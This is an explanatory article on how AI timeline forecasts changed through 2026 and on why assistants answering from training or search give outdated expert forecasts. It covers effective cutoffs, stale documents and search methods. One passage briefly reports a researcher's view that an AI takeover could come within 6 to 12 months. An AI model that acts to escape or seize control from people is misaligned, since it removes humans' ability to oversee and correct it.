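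By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. They forecast the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both lowered their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), because new models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. On a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

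In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved slightly earlier again and gave full distributions for the same milestone.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

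The three forecasters work together and start from the same model. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Quoting only "the AI 2027 team's forecast" leaves out nearly all of this.

The August update also offers a simple calculation that a reader can redo. "Uplift" is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1 (the part that AI adds). The wait in months is then:

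5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. Two other methods, based on METR's time horizon and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4. With everything else unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

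These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that, before August, the authors hadn't settled whether to allow for such slowdowns, and some of them explicitly weren't doing so. Comparisons with their earlier forecasts are therefore a little rough.

The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Lifland's median had been about 2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate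 all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Its authors wrote it quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

The group moved its dates earlier mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In December 2025 the group had moved them later, partly because it expected AI to speed up AI research less. Eleven months later, METR examined that speedup at Anthropic and found it was large. An assistant relying only on the December 2025 revision would get both the dates and the direction of the latest change wrong.

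Others had already drawn firm conclusions from the longer forecasts. In November 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now thought it would probably not come this decade. Kokotajlo's apparent agreement with such a critic made a good story, but it was out of date within a year.

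### Other individuals, and a small poll

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on a podcast, also changed position in November 2026. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, possibly only months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. Patel's date for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field is 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

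The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) will yield AI better than any human expert.

Some of the starkest statements from that month are not AI timelines. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That concerns when people might lose control, so an assistant shouldn't list it as a date for human-level AI.

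The most recent poll of researchers is the one Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9. According to Playtech, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. About two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would within five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so many of them must expect one soon. Because the poll had only 103 respondents and defined AGI loosely, it is better evidence that short timelines are common among researchers than of how common they are.

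### Where each group stands in December 2026

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL: machines could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | AGI on sale for all mainly non-physical occupations, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 (about 2057 without the condition) |
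| LEAP superforecasters | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Between July and October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | Between July and October 2026 | "General" AI, with stricter tests | November 2030 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 1 to 9, 2026 | AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 66% say within five years or already here |
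| AI Futures Project authors | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 27, 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

For the AI Futures Project, the date listed is the publication date. Most of the newer forecasts give earlier arrival dates, but several of them are for AI that does research or office work, which could arrive long before AI that can also do physical work such as plumbing.

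### Whose forecasts were too slow

Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in the 18 months before October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compares several groups' forecasts, and some personal ones, with what happened. Todd reports that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

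| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
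| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most panelists' forecasts were even lower. One cause was doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Another was a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

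The most striking miss comes from the ESPAI. In December 2024, the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

That answer also fits badly with the same researchers' date of 2042 for HLMI, when machines can do every task better than people. Solving open mathematics problems is one of those tasks, so its date should be no later than 2042. This inconsistency looks like the pattern behind the late FAOL dates, where naming one difficult job makes automation seem further away. The miss is therefore good evidence against the researchers' dates for particular intellectual feats, but weaker evidence against their HLMI date. If anything, it suggests that the HLMI date is more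 believable than the later FAOL date.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The measures that exceeded forecasts are mainly benchmarks with answers that a computer can check, plus the revenue of two companies. HLMI covers every task, including physical and messy ones, and success at mathematics may not carry over to those.

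Forecasters have also erred by predicting dates that were too early. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than users had predicted in early 2020. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. A single passed median proves little, since the forecasters gave even odds of a later date, but it does show that the most bullish forecast available at a given moment isn't automatically the safest. Events also moved more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace by its authors' own estimate in August.

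Superforecasters made a poor showing, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. No comparable evidence exists for forecasts decades ahead. Superforecasters have also been changing their forecasts faster than the experts have. In LEAP's Wave 8 they gave earlier median dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon (2028, compared with the experts' 2030), so an assistant that has learned to treat superforecasters as the more conservative group is out of date.

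### Should recent or accurate forecasters count for more?

The best argument for favoring recent forecasts is how fast opinion has moved. Between the last two rounds of the ESPAI, the HLMI date moved earlier by a little over four years for each year that passed. If researchers' views have kept shifting at that pace, the December 2024 figure is now about eight years later than the date they would give today.

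The November evidence also surprised people who had expected much less. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate was about 2 times. Because the evidence surprised such careful people, a panel that answered in May would probably answer differently now.

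When several prominent forecasters revise their timelines in the same month, they can appear to confirm one another while relying on the same evidence. Many of the November revisions rely heavily on METR's report, which covers a single company. METR would not be surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, and its cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reports. Even thezvi, who thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

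A second objection concerns the benchmarks behind many forecasts of short timelines. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that, compared with METR's tasks, models' time horizon at 50% success was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies.

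Naam's criticism applies most to the April forecasts, because those relied mainly on the time-horizon trend. The November forecasts rely more on METR's direct look at Anthropic, for which Naam had little or no data. Progress could well have been slower on everyday work at OpenAI and faster on research at Anthropic.

Track record is an even weaker basis for choosing between sources. Eighteen months of unexpectedly fast progress would make anyone who leans toward early dates look accurate, whether from insight or habit. The heads of AI companies predicted that period well, but they also gain from investors believing that AGI is near, so their longer-range claims need separate checking. For example, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out what progress would have to look like along the way and concludes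 that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

Much of this dispute depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks when experts expect human-level AI is asking about opinion, and experts' past mistakes don't make a report of their current views less accurate. LEAP is the best main source for that question in December 2026 because its members are identifiable experts, they answered this year, and their forecast comes with a definition and a distribution. An assistant should also cite the ESPAI, which reached far more researchers, and the November forecasts, as a sign that informed opinion has probably moved earlier since May. Citing only the individuals would be a mistake, since an assistant could support almost any date between 2027 and 2040 by choosing whom to quote.

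"When will human-level AI arrive?" is a factual question, so forecasters' past accuracy should count. Those who expected fast progress have earned some extra weight, particularly on coding, mathematics and AI research. They have earned less on when machines will do every job, because nobody has yet had the chance to be right about that. A single weighted average of all the groups would not help with either question, because averaging a date for an automated AI researcher with a date for full automation gives a meaningless result.

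## How old an assistant's picture of expert opinion is

In December 2026, an assistant that answers from its training alone has no ESPAI figure newer than October 2023, so its picture of researchers' opinion is 38 months old. An assistant that searches the web can find the December 2024 figure, which is 24 months old. A newer model shortens either delay only slightly, because most of the time passes before any developer collects the text.

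### From fieldwork to the user's question

The table follows the October 2023 survey through three of Anthropic's Claude models to a question asked in December 2026.

| Months spent on each step | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork to publication (January 2024) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Publication to training cutoff | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| Training cutoff to release | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Release to question | 6 | 3 | 1 |
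| Total | 38 | 38 | 38 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9 for the oldest of the three models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for Fable 5.2, and claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model* puts its release in November.

The totals must match because all three columns start and end in the same months. Moving the cutoff from January to June 2026 added no newer results from this survey, because AI Impacts published no new round in between.

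Three things account for the 38 months. For the first 14, AI Impacts had not yet surveyed researchers again. For the next 21, researchers had answered but the results weren't out. Only the last three months, since September 2026, are due to the training cutoff. Even an assistant with perfect web search would have given 2047 in August 2026.

The gap will keep growing for people who keep using these models. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 1, 2027, by which time the survey answers behind its 2047 figure will be 47 months old. A model can have the 2042 figure in its training data only if its cutoff is September 2026 or later. If developers again take three to five months from cutoff to release, the first such models will arrive between December 2026 and February 2027, when the 2024 answers will already be two years old.

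Cheaper models can have older knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic's fastest model was Haiku 4.5, at a tenth of Fable 5.1's price. Its knowledge was most reliable only up to February 2025, 16 months before Fable 5.1's cutoff. Anthropic replaced it with Haiku 5.5 in October, but users of an app often can't tell which model is answering them.

Sources that publish faster suffer much less from the early steps, so for them the training cutoff matters more.

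| Source | Newest figure by June 2026 | Age in December 2026 | Newest figure a search could find | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | October 2023 | 38 months | December 2024 | 24 months |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | 8 months | November 2026 | 1 month |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 6 months | December 2026 | Days |

These are best cases, since they assume the training data includes the newest figure. Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026, so it could include the AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision but not the one from April, which went in the opposite direction.

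LEAP is the best main source on current expert opinion, but a model is unlikely to have learned LEAP's latest AGI forecast. The panel finished answering on May 11, 2026, so the results would have had to appear online and enter the training data within about seven weeks to reach a model with a June cutoff.

### The 2024 survey's publication delay

Grace and colleagues posted their preprint on AI Impacts' 2023 survey on January 5, 2024, only ten weeks after respondents finished on October 24. The next round of the survey took 21 months to publish.

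In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, posted in July 2025, forum user AlexChalk (2025) asked for surveys from 2024 or 2025 because the ones already known were getting old. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, replied two days later that its 2024 results should be out soon. On October 31, AI Impacts published its methodology FAQ, which still listed the results as "coming soon". They came out almost a year later.

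If the 2024 round had come out as quickly as the 2023 one, its results would have been public by March 2025. The 2042 date could then have been in the training data of all three Fable models, and the newest ESPAI figure in that data would be 24 months old, the same age as the one a search finds.

During the wait, careful writers kept publishing the 2047 date because it was still the newest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, correctly attributes the date to "a 2023 survey", but its reference for the survey gives 2025, the year of the journal version. After that version came out, at least one blog post presented the survey as brand new.

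Training data from 2025 and 2026 therefore included many pages that cited 2047. Filtering for recently written documents would not have helped, since these pages repeated older opinions.

### Why knowledge can end before the training data does

The calculations so far use the stated cutoffs, but developers sometimes give a second, earlier date. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025, six months earlier. The gap was two months for Claude Opus 4.1 and one month for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

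Anthropic states on a help page that Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but the page omits the earlier date of February 2025 given in the developer documentation. A user who reads only the help page will think the model's knowledge is five months more recent than it is.

For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the two dates fall in the same month. Anthropic may have become better at covering the final months before a cutoff, or it may now set the reliable date differently, and only an outside test could show which.

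Training data contains little about recent months because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose ten new web pages each month quote whichever survey result is newest. By June 2026, the October 2023 result would be on about 290 pages, and one published in May 2026 would be on 10 or 20. Even if a developer trained a model on every page on the web, the old result would appear in the training data at least 14 times as often as the new one.

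Copies of old pages make the imbalance worse. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly downloads large parts of the web. A new crawl includes pages that nobody has edited for years, as well as copies of old articles on other sites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but can miss copies with slightly different wording or formatting.

The main early work on this problem, *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024), introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a subject reflects. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), *Dated Data* found that effective cutoffs differed substantially from stated ones and traced the difference to outdated pages in Common Crawl and failures to remove duplicates.

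*Dated Data* relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, based on the probability it gives to each piece after seeing the ones before it. A model that gives every correct piece a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every correct piece a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10. Researchers can compare a model's perplexity on versions of the same document from different dates. If the 2022 version has the lowest perplexity, the model probably learned the subject mainly from text of about that age, whatever its stated cutoff.

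This method can date a model's knowledge of each subject separately, which is what matters for AI timelines. But it needs the model's probabilities, which companies usually don't reveal for their commercial models, so it works mainly on models that anyone can download.

### Measuring the effective cutoff with news questions

Pęzik and colleagues avoid this problem by asking questions and grading the answers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items dated 2021 to 2025. They then hand-picked 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. That is about seven questions per week of news.

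Each model has to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scores every answer from 0 (no match with the correct answer) to 2 (a full match). On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders (kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83). Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.

An algorithm then searches for sudden drops in the scores over time. It divides the timeline into stretches so that the scores within each stretch stay close to their average. It applies a penalty for every extra break so that it doesn't mark each low-scoring week as a cutoff.

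| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Breaks found | "I don't know" or evasive answers after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

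Grok-4 did about as well as its developer promised. For Claude Sonnet 4, the last break is close to January 2025, the date up to which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable. Its training data ran until March, so the earlier date was the better guide.

GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest case of a model whose knowledge ended early, ten months before its stated cutoff. The gap matters because the 2023 ESPAI results came out during it, in January 2024. The model should have learned that survey's date of 2047 if the stated cutoff were accurate, but the measured cutoff suggests it may have learned little beyond the 2022 round, whose date AI Impacts originally reported as 2059. Anyone who asks it in December 2026 could get an opinion that is 52 months old and 17 years away from the latest ESPAI date.

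The models' stated cutoffs were inaccurate, so asking an assistant how current its knowledge is doesn't replace measuring it. Grok-4's stated cutoff was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, two years before the break that the test found.

The breaks in February 2023 are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 then, and to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained such models in stages, first on data up to early 2023 and later on a smaller amount of newer text. But five of the 16 highest-scoring models in their ranking, from four different companies, have their first break in the same two weeks of February 2023. It seems unlikely that all four companies ended a training stage then. A shared source of web data could explain the pattern, as could a change in the questions' difficulty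 from that month on.

Refusals also complicate the measurement. Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and such a model can score zero on something it did learn. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals for this reason, but an answer of "I don't know" doesn't show whether the model never learned the information or was trained to decline the question.

The questions also concern news stories covered by an average of ten outlets each. A survey of AI researchers gets far less coverage, so a model's effective cutoff for expert opinion could easily be earlier than its cutoff for news.

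### Outdated answers that look like good ones

A model that hasn't learned about the latest survey of experts can still answer with the previous survey's result, which also fits the question, whereas it has no earlier answer to give about a shooting it hasn't learned about. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 behave very differently on news after their last breaks, but even a model that readily answers "I don't know" about recent events may not do so when someone asks what experts expect.

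Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US limits, and its answer didn't mention that its information might be out of date. The EU had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, four months after the model's probable cutoff. The question didn't include a date or a word like "latest", and most questions about AI timelines don't either.

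Facts that people write down do go out of date in large numbers. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took five popular tests of factual knowledge, published between 2017 and 2023, and picked out the questions whose answers can change. They then compared each official answer with what a web search found in July 2025. The share of outdated answers was:

D = (number of official answers that differ from the current answer) / (number of questions whose answers can change)

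D ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. Both tests date from 2019, so the kind of question seems to matter more than its age. Errors in the search process may explain some of the mismatches, since human reviewers judged only about 90% of the retrieved answers to be faithful to the evidence. Even if all those errors were counted as outdated answers, at least an eighth of the changeable answers in every test would still have changed.

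This evidence is about outdated answer keys, and the language models did fairly well. In 70% of the comparisons, the eight models' answers matched current facts more often than they matched the official answers. Newer training does bring newer knowledge, but the ESPAI had no newer result for models to learn until September 2026.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and these passages can be old. Without the passages, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave answers that matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the answer key. When it was given the passages, its answers matched the answer key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts. An old document in the input can thus lead a model to an outdated answer that it would otherwise have avoided.

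*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) studies outdated memories more directly. It covers 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company, with the exact dates of every change. These dates let the researchers separate answers that were once correct from invented ones. The six models tested had cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

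When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel. The correct answer was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, 21 months before the model's training data ended in September 2022. A single answer proves little, but users would see errors like this from a model whose effective cutoff is well before its stated one.

Elbadry and colleagues then tested ways to detect such answers. Some existing methods measure the model's uncertainty, for example by how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, or how much its answers vary when someone asks repeatedly. Others look for signs that an answer is false. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen outdated fact gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen current one. The existing methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, where random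 guessing scores 0.5.

A model can be as confident about an outdated fact as about a current one. Software that searches the web only when the model seems unsure will therefore often skip the search for questions about AI timelines, because a model trained on hundreds of pages that give 2047 as the expert forecast is likely to be confident in that date.

The researchers did find a signal inside the models that separates changed facts from unchanged ones. They found it by training a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values. On facts not seen in training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95. They limited this comparison to questions about years after each model's cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have done well just by detecting a recent year in the question.

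In another test, pairs of models received identical questions, with one model trained before a fact changed and the other trained after. The probe gave the earlier model the higher warning score at least 97.5% of the time. It is less clear what the probe detects, since no model can have stored a change that happened after its training data ended. It may be detecting which facts are likely to change, or how little the model knows about the latest period. Using the probe requires access to the model's internal values and a collection of facts with known dates, and the study did not test it on survey results.

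For AI timelines, then, the case that assistants give outdated answers rests on the publication dates and on these findings about other subjects. The comparison is imperfect because an answer naming a coach becomes false when the coach leaves, while the statement that researchers gave 2047 in October 2023 stays true. An answer about timelines goes out of date only if it presents 2047 as what experts expect now.

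Kauk's test of models on extinction risk is closer to the subject, but its results don't show which survey the models had learned from. The models' typical answer was 10%, which fits either the 2023 or the 2024 round of ESPAI. The 2023 median was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts, and the 2024 median was 10% on the general version, according to Portfolio. Answers about HLMI dates would be easier to match to a round, because the dates in the two rounds differ by five years.

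## Retrieving current forecasts and checking their dates

A web search in December 2026 can find the 2042 date for HLMI that current models missed in training. It also finds pages that give 2047, some of them only months old. Searching therefore helps only if the assistant can work out when experts held each view, and it often can't do that from the page's date.

### How much searching helps

*FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023), an early paper on adding search results to a model's input, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 fixed questions, many with answers that change. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) point out in *LiveNewsBench* that strong models can now answer much of FreshQA from memory, partly because its answers often change slowly and predictably. Their test uses new questions from recent news, with an update planned every quarter. Scores range from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model,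 the software around it and how much searching it may do.

The most useful recent figures come from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested each model with and without search on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. The questions came from three existing tests, including FreshQA.

| Model, at high reasoning effort | Correct without search | Correct with search | Cost per question without search | Cost per question with search |
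|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 70% | 4 cents | 8 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 65% | 3 cents | 49 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 49% | 4 cents | 29 cents |

The costs exclude search fees, which totaled about $50 for the whole study. Nearly half of the questions come from a test whose writers revised each one until leading models failed it, so results on everyday questions should be better.

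The gain depends heavily on the search tool, so developers can't assume that adding one will make a strong model more accurate. GPT-5.4 scored 49% from memory and 70% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41% with Tavily, a commercial search service, and 36% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, improved with every tool. With 144 questions, a gap of a few points could be chance, but GPT-5.4's drop from 49% to 36% probably isn't.

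Most of the failures happened after a successful search. Of the GPT-5.4 failures that Hu and colleagues examined, 89% involved mishandling the evidence, while 28% involved a bad query or missing evidence (some involved both).

An outdated page can also spoil an answer that the model would have got right alone. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software documentation or platform rules had reversed. They asked models about each case with no document, then again with a genuine but outdated one, and measured:

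P = (answers right without the document but wrong with it) / (answers right without the document)

P was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model when they were not told to trust the document. Telling them to follow it raised P to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document. When the document was current, the open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

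Models that have learned the 2042 date will start to appear around now, and these results suggest that an old page could make them answer 2047 instead. However, the tests supplied one document at a time, while a real search returns several.

### The search, step by step

| Step | Cost | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the question needs a search | Almost nothing | Never |
| Search by source and month | One query per source | The user asked about a different source |
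| Open the organizer's own page | About 2.5 cents for a long page | The search result already shows the organizer's figure, fieldwork date and definition |
| Find the fieldwork date and the definition | Nothing extra once the page is open | Never |
| Look for a later round | One more query, sometimes another page | The source updates its figure continuously, as Metaculus does |

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should search, since it can be as high for outdated facts as for current ones. A rule based on the question's subject works better. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and whether that rate is fixed or depends on the context. Answers about AI timelines change at no fixed rate. The newest published ESPAI date stayed the same for 32 months, while the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts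 four times in the 12 months to November 2026. The simplest rule is to search whenever someone asks what experts or forecasters expect, and to answer from memory only when the question names a past round, such as the 2023 survey.

A general-purpose filter for time-sensitive questions could wrongly exclude questions about expert forecasts. To select time-sensitive questions for their study of aging benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues told a model to exclude anything "subjective or opinion-based". That was sensible for their purpose, because nobody can keep an answer key for "What is the best medicine?" But we can check what experts expect, even though their expectations are opinions. If a developer reused the rule, the assistant might never search for them.

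The search query should name a source. "When will AGI arrive?" mostly brings up articles about forecasts, while "LEAP AGI forecast 2026" or "AI Futures Project timelines update November 2026" is more likely to find the forecasts themselves. Hu and colleagues list a wrong date in the query as one type of failure. A model could easily make that mistake by adding the last year well covered in its training data, so the software should put today's date in the model's input. For a slow source such as the ESPAI, the query should ask for the latest results without naming a month, because a query for "December 2026" could miss a page from September.

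LiveNewsBench's standard setup allows five search queries and five page visits per question, which is enough to check the ESPAI, LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project once each. Each query returns ten results with a title, a URL and a short extract.

Most of the expense of searching comes from the text the model reads. GPT-5.4 took in about 41,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) per question with search, compared with about 100 without. The study's costs work out to roughly $1.25 per million input tokens, so reading a 20,000-token page once costs about 2.5 cents. That is worth spending to avoid giving a date that is wrong by a decade, but it adds up for an app with millions of users. Such an app could run the search once a day and store the results for everyone who asks.

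Sometimes the assistant needs only the abstract. The journal abstract by Grace and colleagues opens with "In October 2023" and gives the number of respondents, a plain description of the HLMI milestone, and the years by which the forecast gives it a 10% and a 50% chance. The preprint's abstract opens with the size of the survey instead, so an extract from it could easily leave out when people answered.

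### Finding the fieldwork date

The 2023 survey shows why software can't simply read a date from the top of a page.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 17, 2023 | AI Impacts published its web page about the survey |
| October 2023 | Researchers answered |
| January 5, 2024 | The preprint appeared |
| January 29, 2024 | AI Impacts last updated its page |
| April 30, 2024 | The organizers revised the preprint |
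| 2025 | The journal version appeared |

The first date on AI Impacts' page for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is two months before any experts responded. The month when they responded appears only in the page's text.

The fieldwork date may also be in an unexpected place. In the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's Wave 8, the launch date of April 20, 2026 appears in brackets after a baseline for METR's time-horizon benchmark. If a program extracts only "2026", its users can't tell from that date that most of the panel's answering period came before METR's Mythos result.

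The assistant should copy each forecast's definition along with its date. Hu and colleagues found that newer pages on a slightly different question can mislead models, which may treat them as updates. For example, an AI Futures Project date for the Automated Coder is newer than LEAP's date for AGI but doesn't replace it.

### Looking for a later round

A link to an update may not lead to the newest figure. The AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in January 2026. A note at the top now links to the April update, but the group published further updates in August and November. An assistant should keep looking for later updates until it reaches the newest post, or start from the group's list of posts.

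Researchers may also have answered a newer round of a survey whose results aren't published yet. Katja Grace's July 2025 reply to AlexChalk gave no new figure, but it showed that 2047 would soon be out of date. An assistant that finds such a notice can still report 2047 and add that researchers have answered again since.

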